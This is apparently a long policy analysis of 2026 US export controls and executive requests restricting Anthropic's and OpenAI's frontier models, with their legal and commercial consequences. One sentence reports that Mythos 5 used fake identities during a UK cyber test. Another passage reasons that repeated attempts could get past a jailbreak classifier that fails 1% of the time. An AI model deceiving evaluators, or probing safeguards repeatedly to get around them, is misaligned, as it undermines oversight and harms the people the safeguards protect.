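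Section 4812 of the Act also lets the President control Americans' activities relating to foreign military intelligence services, whether or not anything is exported, but the letter apparently did not use this power. BIS adopted rules on such activities in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). The power could plausibly stop Anthropic from serving a Chinese intelligence unit over the internet, and would avoid the argument about remote access, but it could not easily support a ban on Canadian lawyers using the model.

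Three days after the letter, and before Bloomberg had published its text, Rozenshtein concluded that the government had a "facially plausible" legal framework. That conclusion still seems fair for a narrow control on weights or exploit code. But the order Commerce wrote depends on all three premises, and the one about remote access contradicts what BIS had told companies for 17 years.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

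Anthropic did not challenge the directive in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). It said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reports.

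Legion's main claim was that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, but it also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes publications and films. Congress has barred the President from using emergency economic powers to restrict trade in such materials. The Reform Act applies the same limit to export controls in Section 4813(b) and again, for emerging technologies, in Section 4817(b)(4), although Harvard Law Review describes the export regulations as lacking it. The limit has exceptions for some materials controlled on security grounds. A court might also decide that working exploit code is not informational material, though Legion's argument is much stronger for a legal memo written by Fable 5.

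Section 4821 of the Act exempts export-control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. That law lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or badly explained. A company can still bring a constitutional claim against an export control, or argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confined the second argument to cases where an agency has violated a specific prohibition in a statute.

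This makes the informational-materials claim more important than it first appears. A judge could leave a dispute over the meaning of "release" to Commerce, because it concerns how far a power extends. But Section 4817(b)(4) states that the Secretary "may not" control certain things, which is the kind of specific prohibition the Supreme Court had in mind.

A company could also disobey a letter and defend itself when BIS tried to fine it, since the Act guarantees a formal hearing before any civil penalty. Few executives would do this, because disobeying could also lead to a prison sentence.

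Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation led to a fuller review, in which the government had to give the court the administrative record behind its decision. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge wrote that "the record is slim." Commerce has not had to defend the June letter publicly in the same way.

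The government lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case has been publicly reported. Courts usually dismiss a lawsuit as moot once the order it challenges has been withdrawn. Legion could respond that Commerce might impose the controls again, and Kessler's testimony in July would support that argument. But a customer that has regained access to its model has little reason to pay for years of litigation, so courts may not test the legal theory behind the letter until Commerce uses it again.

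### Would blocking a model be a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts are more suspicious of such orders than of punishment after the fact.

The closest earlier case also involved an export rule. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the law treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence. A federal district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which gives instructions to a machine, and that the case set no binding precedent.

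By the same reasoning, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They also think it probably protects text that people create with a model. Legion's lawyers may therefore have a better speech claim than Anthropic. The government could answer that its letter did not forbid Americans in the United States from using Fable 5, and that Anthropic chose to shut everyone out. A court would have to decide whether officials are responsible for a result that was easy to foresee.

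Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" prior restraints, such as an order forbidding a newspaper to print a story, from "administrative" ones, such as a licensing system. Courts uphold a classic restraint only if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, but they may accept an administrative one if the procedure is fair. Mark and Scher expect a court to treat limits on releasing a model, or on access to it through an interface, as administrative.

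In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required licensing officials to decide quickly and to allow prompt review by a judge. The June letter did poorly by both standards. It stayed in force until BIS chose to revise or rescind it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, and Section 4821 limits what a judge can review.

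The government would argue that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers rather than ideas. That argument is persuasive for exploit code but much less so for everything else people wrote with Fable 5. A pre-release licensing law with published criteria, a deadline and an appeal would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher doubt that an agency could create such a licensing system under existing law, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise decisions of such economic and political importance.

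### What BIS has done since June

Commerce loosened its restrictions without giving up its legal theory. On 26 June it sent Anthropic a second letter exempting certain organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Reddie reports that the exemption covered "deemed exports and reexports" to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. Under that wording, a foreign employee's use of the model still counts as an export. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models.

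At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier models, and pointed to the June executive order as the current framework. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that the industry now knew the bureau could restrict a model if its developer did not follow the order's voluntary route. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

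BIS has not published a control on AI models or new guidance on remote access since then. No further letter to an AI developer about its models is publicly known, though an undisclosed one could exist.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know before a launch whether a model was likely to need a licence, and the same standard would apply to all of them. The listing would not settle the dispute over remote use, because even a listed item needs a licence only when someone exports it.

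## Negotiated exceptions: how the restricted models returned

The Commerce Department restored access to Anthropic's models in two steps. On 26 June 2026 it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The first step was a negotiated exception, in which a company and the government agree to allow named users or uses while a restriction stays in place. Export law also has more ordinary ways to permit a transaction.

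| Route | Who benefits? | How does it come about? | What happens to the restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The applicant, for the transactions it described | The company applies to BIS, and other departments review the application | It stays |
| Licence exception in the regulations | Any exporter that meets the published conditions | The exporter checks the conditions itself and needs no individual approval | It stays |
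| Negotiated exception | The users or uses named in the deal | The company and officials agree on terms | It stays for everyone else |
| Withdrawal of the control | Everyone | Officials cancel the requirement | It ends |

One licence exception, for example, lets travellers take certain controlled laptops and tools abroad for a limited time. Its terms are public, but those of a negotiated exception may be known only to the people who agreed on them.

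Anthropic could have applied for licences, but BIS would have started from a presumption of denial, so a deal with the Commerce Secretary was more promising.

### The letter of 26 June

Lutnick addressed his letter to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, who had met Lutnick and other senior officials during the talks. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Dario Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction.

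The letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on a list called Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June, so the list probably left out dozens of them, including all the foreign ones.

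An American bank with only American staff had never needed an exemption, but it had lost access to Mythos 5 in the worldwide shutdown. Because the letter also covered foreign employees, Anthropic could serve any organisation on the list without checking its users' nationality.

Fable 5 stayed under the June restrictions. Lutnick wrote that other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first. That makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than the classifiers protecting a public product. Oddly, Anthropic's foreign employees could now use Mythos 5 but not the better-protected Fable 5.

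Lutnick formally decided who was on the list and reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It is unclear who wrote the first draft. Commerce gave neither the number of organisations nor the selection criteria, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*. Anthropic described the recipients as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", which fits a power company but does not explain why one power company was chosen over another.

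Under the exception, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to organisations the government had approved. This was a large change from Project Glasswing, where Anthropic picked the partners and reportedly gave about 50 of them access before telling officials.

Parts of the NSA, which had pushed for export controls before Fable 5 came out, also lost access to Mythos 5 because of the June order, according to a Nextgov/FCW report cited by GovConWire. The agency had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in internal networks. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports, however, that some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview during the suspension.

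### The withdrawal of 30 June

Four days later, and 18 days after the order, Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any more. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the post. Fable 5 returned to general release on Anthropic's services the next day, 1 July, and was to follow on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

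According to Anthropic's own post, the company restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations only after the approval of 26 June, and on 30 June it was still preparing to bring back Fable 5. This contradicts some accounts that put the return in mid-June, such as that of Tech Jack Solutions, which lists the models as "reportedly restored with nationality controls" by 19 June.

The withdrawal came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. The warning added no legal power, since BIS could have sent a new letter without it. But it put Anthropic on notice that officials would treat a broken commitment as a reason to act.

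Lutnick based the decision on a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, chiefly the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain them. It is hard to tell from outside what had reduced that risk. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* found it unclear what Anthropic had changed, particularly to prevent access by foreign nationals. The only technical change Anthropic described in detail was a classifier. It limits what a foreign intelligence officer can get from Fable 5 but does not stop the officer from opening an account, and it does not explain why Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, no longer needed a licence.

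### The new classifier

With the government's help, Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. If the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases the model may give some information, but the company says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is wrong, an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 resists others.

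The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes the security benefit harder to assess, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's own tests. Requests that the classifier blocks therefore go to a model that can fulfill them, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also intervene. On that evidence, the classifier fixed the fault that officials had complained about but did not greatly reduce what attackers could do.

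The classifier also affects legitimate users, because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and those requests go to the weaker model too. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, although it had estimated before launch how often the original safeguards would trigger. The company promised to reduce these false alarms. In August it did so for a different classifier, letting through many more harmless biology questions, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains. No similar update to the June cyber classifier is publicly known.

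The only source for CAISI's favourable verdict on the old and new safeguards is Anthropic. CAISI has not made its own account public, so outsiders cannot tell how long its staff spent on the tests or what they tried. The verdict is also awkward for the government because it covers the safeguards in place when Commerce issued its order. If CAISI still thought the underlying model too dangerous to export, a better classifier would be a strange reason to lift the controls.

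### What Anthropic promised

In his 26 June letter, Lutnick mentioned only a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". By 30 June the list had grown to three. Anthropic published its own list of four the same day, with more detail and a somewhat different emphasis.

| Commerce's letter of 30 June | Closest commitment in Anthropic's post | How could officials tell that Anthropic had broken it? |
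|---|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and share new safeguards for independent testing | With difficulty, because there is no published deadline or definition of "significant" |
| Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Easily if Anthropic gave no access, but not if it gave too little, because the post sets no number of days |
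| Report malicious activity to the government | Notify officials of significant misuse and share threat reports before publication | Only if they learned of the activity from someone else |
| No direct equivalent | Set up dedicated research teams and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research | With difficulty, because the post gives no amount |
| No direct equivalent | Work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry | Hardly at all, because success also depends on competitors |

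Commerce enforces the commitments in the first three rows and could respond to a breach by restoring the controls. Neither Commerce nor Anthropic has announced a penalty for failing to meet those in the last two rows, though officials might treat such a failure as a change in circumstances. Nothing public suggests that any of the commitments is a contract or carries criminal or civil penalties, as the original order did. Customers and competitors have no evident way to enforce the commitments.

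Restoring the controls could take Fable 5 away from every customer again, so officials might overlook small breaches such as a late report. The legal grounds for restoring them also depend on a danger to national security, which a broken promise alone does not establish. Commerce could plausibly argue that the risk had risen if Anthropic hid a serious jailbreak, but its case would be much weaker if the company supplied less computing power than officials had hoped for.

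Anthropic has little protection under the bargain. Wingrove and Metz report that US officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their concerns. The public does not know how the officials defined those concerns. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change", and he decides whether they have.

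Anthropic may still keep its promises for commercial reasons. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Shares in a company are harder to sell if the government might switch off its main product again. Some of the commitments also required little new effort, since Anthropic had been giving government testers early access for nearly two years. Providing the dedicated teams and computing power probably takes more.

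### A fast deal with few public terms

The best argument for a negotiated exception is speed. Commerce had the first users back on Mythos 5 in 14 days, while a new regulation could easily have taken months. The department's spokesman, Benno Kass, presented those two weeks as proof that it could protect security without giving up American leadership in AI. This is only partly convincing, because the government was repairing a disruption its own order had caused. An exception written into the order on 12 June could have spared the power companies and banks on the list two weeks without access.

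The deal also fitted its terms to the risk better than the original order did. Commerce first restored access for organisations with systems to defend, then reopened the public product after Anthropic had changed its safeguards. This sequence would have been hard to write into a general rule in June, because nobody knew then how quickly Anthropic could produce a fix. Mayer Brown adds that directives and negotiations do not rule out more tailored controls later.

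The deal, however, gives the next developer little guidance. Neither Commerce nor Anthropic has published the test results that would justify a similar exception, the share of attacks a safeguard must block, or the kind of organisation that counts as a trusted partner. The commitments bind only Anthropic, and a rival with an equally capable model cannot cite the deal as a precedent if its own model is restricted. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners on the same day, but under a separate arrangement. A bank left off Annex A also had no published way to apply or appeal, even if a competitor was on the list.

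Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this unpredictability confuses markets and does not benefit security. Reddie thinks the exception did little to settle which risks justify intervention. At the July House hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Kessler, the head of BIS, told another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global.

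Kessler has a point about volume, since a long rulebook could slow down defenders too. But Commerce could easily have fixed the deal's main weakness by publishing the eligibility criteria and the conditions for lifting the controls, while keeping the jailbreak and the names on the list secret. Anthropic, which got its models back through private talks, asked in the same post for a "durable, transparent process" that applies equally to all developers.

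### Foreign partners after June

At the start of June, just before the order, Anthropic was expanding its Glasswing programme internationally, from roughly 50 organisations to about 200 in more than 15 countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* names Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

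The 30 June withdrawal removed the legal barrier for all of them, but Techzine reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. The list drawn up for the exception therefore stayed in use after the restriction ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to domestic and international partners. It may have had its own security reasons to move slowly, but it also knew that Commerce could bring the controls back.

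The European Commission confirmed on 1 July that the EU had not yet received access to Claude Mythos, saying Anthropic's offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Chatham House incorrectly describes the EU as having lost access in June and presumably regained it.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only, but not to the newer Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that this came more than three months after the agreement in principle, while OpenAI gave the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The export controls account for less than three weeks of that delay. Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would have.

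From 21 August, Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, without direct access to the model. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) does not limit this service to American customers. The company was still working with the US government on direct access through Glasswing and favouring operators of critical infrastructure with strict security controls.

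By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to the newest version through Anthropic's verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Annex A offered no such route, and the company's description of it mentions no nationality requirement. Anthropic has not said how many of the foreign partners from early June have direct access again, or whether US officials can still veto an applicant.

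## Executive requests: GPT-5.6 and the British testers

On 26 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department let the first organisations back onto Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers. The White House had asked for this limit, though no legal order required it.

An executive request like this one cites no statute and states no penalty, so a company that refuses breaks no law.

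This informality makes a request very hard to challenge in court. Legion LegalTech could sue over the loss of Fable 5 because Commerce had issued an order and named the laws behind it. When the government only makes a request, the decision to hold a model back legally belongs to the company, so a customer who loses access has no government decision to challenge unless they can persuade a judge that the request was really a command.

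Requests also leave few records. Bloomberg published the June letter to Anthropic four days after Commerce sent it, but the text of the GPT-5.6 request is not public and may not exist, since officials can make a request by phone. Freedom-of-information law only helps if a document exists and the agency releases it. The Information reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) withheld key documents on the August testing framework despite the government's September agreement with the nonprofit that sued for them. Press reports name ONCD as a source of both requests described below.

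A request also doesn't need an end date or conditions for ending it. The company may legally go ahead whenever it likes, but one that wants to stay on good terms with officials will wait until they say they are satisfied.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, the most capable of which is Sol. OpenAI had been talking to officials about the release since before the directive against Anthropic, and the White House had previewed the model's capabilities. ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked OpenAI to offer it only to a few government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials asked Anthropic to withdraw it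 earlier that month, a request Anthropic declined.

The White House made the request, but other departments soon became involved. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman later said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also took part in the approval process. CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) describes confusion among AI companies about which agency was directing AI regulation.

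According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026), Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He was less specific in public, posting that it was "bad news" that OpenAI was, at the government's request, launching a limited preview instead of the open launch it had planned. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

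| Question | OpenAI in public | Press reports | White House officials in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the customers? | OpenAI had "shared" their participation with the government | The government approved each customer | Decisions on the scope of releases belong to the companies |
| Who decided on general release? | OpenAI planned it for "the coming weeks" | The administration gave the green light on 8 July | The government does not approve releases |

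OpenAI's public wording doesn't make clear whether the company merely sent officials a list of names or needed the officials' consent for every name. Altman's message to staff is better evidence, because he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his employees. But the message became public through a leak to The Information, and OpenAI declined to comment on it to CNN.

Quartz calls the result a "government-curated access list", which may overstate officials' role. "Approving" customers suggests that OpenAI proposed them and officials could reject them. There is no public evidence that officials drew up the list or rejected anyone.

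During the preview, CAISI evaluated the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The public does not know what those concerns were or what OpenAI changed. On 8 July Axios, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. General release began the next day, 13 days after the preview and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

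Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing a possible government stake in the company. A stake would give the government a financial interest in launches that its officials were reviewing.

### Was the delay worth it?

Axios' source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of exploitation skills, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore rated its cyber risk below "critical".

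A delay can give the operators of important systems time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same model, but about 20 customers could not have done much of that in thirteen days. Even in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which had expanded to about 200 organisations by June, repairs had lagged far behind discoveries.

The delay makes more sense as time to test the safeguards. OpenAI says it had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Government testers could still find weaknesses that the company had missed, as they had before. But a short testing period before launch would have given them time to do so without officials approving individual customers.

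OpenAI complied and objected in the same announcement. It wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company loses sales from a delay, but its point about defenders is good. By OpenAI's account, Sol is better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. If so, holding it back hurts defenders more than attackers. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software had no published way to apply for the preview.

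Restricting American models is also less useful if attackers can soon get similar ones elsewhere. About a week after GPT-5.6's general release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat both GPT-5.6 and Fable on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). Kimi K3's result suggests that a long delay would have been much harder to defend than 13 days, though one benchmark does not establish that the model was as good at hacking.

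OpenAI said it agreed because a limited preview was the "strongest path" to a broad release within weeks. It also wanted officials to settle on a repeatable process under the June executive order, whose testing framework did not exist yet. CNN's source called this a "strange moment", with no true federal framework for new models.

### Approval of partner lists

Events in July suggested that the customer-by-customer approach might continue after GPT-5.6. The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI. According to The Next Web, CNBC reported on 17 July that the government would also use it to decide which organisations could get early access to new models. Anthropic would need government approval for its partners in Project Glasswing, as would OpenAI for its partners in Daybreak, a similar programme for its cyber model.

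A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* reports that the official also said companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The denial alone would still allow officials to approve the partners, but choosing partners is surely part of deciding how widely to release a model, so the second statement contradicts CNBC's sources.

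The executive order allows for something in between, inviting developers to select trusted partners together with the government. A company might see the government's role as a veto while officials see it as advice. Neither side has disclosed what happens when they disagree about an applicant, so it is unclear which is right.

### The request about British testers

The second known request concerned Britain's AI Security Institute, which had relied on AI companies to let it examine their models before release. In early September, Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

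Anthropic did not explain the decision. The institute had found in July that Mythos 5 used fake identities during a cyber test, but International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not link the decision to that finding.

A more likely explanation came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have agreed. If Mythos 5.1 was withheld because of the request, officials must have made it at least two weeks before anyone reported it.

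The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior administration official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that means British testers always had to wait for the US to finish, it is hard to reconcile with earlier releases. They helped to test Fable 5's safeguards alongside American officials before its June launch, and they published results on Mythos Preview in April, when Treasury officials were still asking Anthropic for access. The policy was probably only a few months old. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as blocking allies' access to the most powerful models at the start of July.

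Anthropic declined to comment on the request to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", and that it was working with the US government to add more partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the model.

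### How the British case differs

The GPT-5.6 dispute was about customers, whereas the September request limited what another government could learn about products its citizens would soon be using. Companies could comply without delaying a launch. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Kelly links the request to these models. Once they were on public sale, the institute could test them as any customer could. It stood to lose earlier access and the versions with reduced safeguards that developers sometimes give to government testers.

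The official reason is weaker for testers than for customers. A bank or a power company with early access can use a model to find flaws in its own systems, and the US government may want American operators to do that first. The British institute looks for weaknesses in the model and its safeguards, and when the developer fixes them, American users are protected too.

Every extra organisation that holds a powerful model gives spies another chance to steal it, but the developers may be the easier target. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, said in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, excluding the institute does little to prevent theft.

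The US government could reasonably want to see a dangerous American model first, and a short head start would do little harm. But a request to wait "until" the US has finished testing does not guarantee a short one. If the American review ends the day before launch, British testers get one day, and they could lose their chance to test before launch without anyone formally excluding them.

Outsiders would also learn less about the models. The British institute publishes some of its evaluations, while American officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find problems such as jailbreaks.

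### The reversal in October

Britain had no formal way to contest the request, which the White House had made to private American companies. The institute's access depended on those companies' goodwill, so the British government lobbied. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, worked privately to get the decision changed, according to the Telegraph's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

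On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) notes that the administration had made no public announcement and that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The reversal came 17 days after Politico's report and about a month after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Neither the request nor the reversal is documented, so officials could make the same request again before the next launch.

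The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan gave a speech in London titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He argued that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, recalling that early laws to protect child workers achieved little until Parliament created factory inspectors in 1833. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts, but the September episode showed that it had no legal right to see the models.

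### Google, Meta and xAI

The Telegraph reports that the administration had restored British access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Either the request also went to Google, or the Telegraph was describing a general permission. The Telegraph also calls the September request an order, but no legal order is publicly known.

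Google also limited a release at the end of September. It offered Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and gave the US government early access, which Google says was voluntary. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. There is no public sign that officials asked for the restriction, and Google had good reasons of its own for it, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a restriction that officials requested would look the same to the public if the company didn't disclose the request. The public knows about the GPT-5.6 request because an insider talked to reporters and OpenAI then confirmed it.

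There is no publicly known request for Meta or xAI to hold back a model. Meta is a special case because it develops open models, which the August review process excludes, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports. If officials became worried about an open model, a request before release might be their best chance to limit it.

Officials have also asked for broader access without asking companies to restrict anyone else. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies in the voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Access to all models would go well beyond the executive order's early-access provision, which covers only models above the classified cyber threshold.

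On 9 October Trump's AI task force went further and announced that developers "must" report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times mentions no law requiring this and no penalty for failing to do it. If neither exists, the announcement is an executive request, despite the word "must".

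## When does a voluntary process stop being voluntary?

Critics on the left and the right argue that the United States already has de facto licensing for frontier models, even though the June executive order disclaims any such requirement. Their argument goes like this:

1. Officials ask a developer to hold back or withdraw a model.
2. When Anthropic declined such a request in June, the government ordered it to restrict the model.
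3. Other developers know what happened to Anthropic.
4. They therefore do what officials ask.
5. In practice, then, a developer needs officials' approval to release a frontier model.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the government's actions since April together created this system, though no single action did. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) dates the system to the order and treats the limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reached the same conclusion in the week Trump signed the order, reasoning that any company that knew what was good for it would take part.

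Mowshowitz preferred the order to no federal oversight, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But both want Congress to replace the informal system with a law.

### Do the premises hold?

Officials do make requests of developers, and OpenAI and the White House adviser David Sacks have each confirmed one. The White House maintains that developers need no permission to release a model, and Sacks argued in June that the order forbids licensing. But the order's disclaimer doesn't affect other laws, so a developer still has to consider what officials might do under those laws.

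The government restricted Fable 5 within hours of Anthropic's refusal to withdraw it, but the refusal may not have been the reason. Officials had a report of a specific jailbreak, and the NSA had wanted export controls before the launch. If those concerns prompted the order, it doesn't show that companies now need government approval to release a model. This argument is limited, however, because there was no published rule for Anthropic to break. The refusal also seems to have counted against the company, if Axios's source was right that a fix or a pause would have averted the order.

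Other developers knew about the directive, but what they learned from it is less clear. Dean Ball, who once worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to the law firm Steptoe. If it was lawfare, a company on better terms with the administration had less to fear. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits the lawfare explanation. Calvert (2026) recounts in *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to replace the company with "a better and more patriotic service", and that Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation.

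In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, warned the whole industry that his bureau could restrict a model whose developer did not take the order's voluntary route. This warning is the best evidence that the threat extends beyond Anthropic, and it is hard to reconcile with the White House's account. But it cannot explain why OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had done so weeks earlier.

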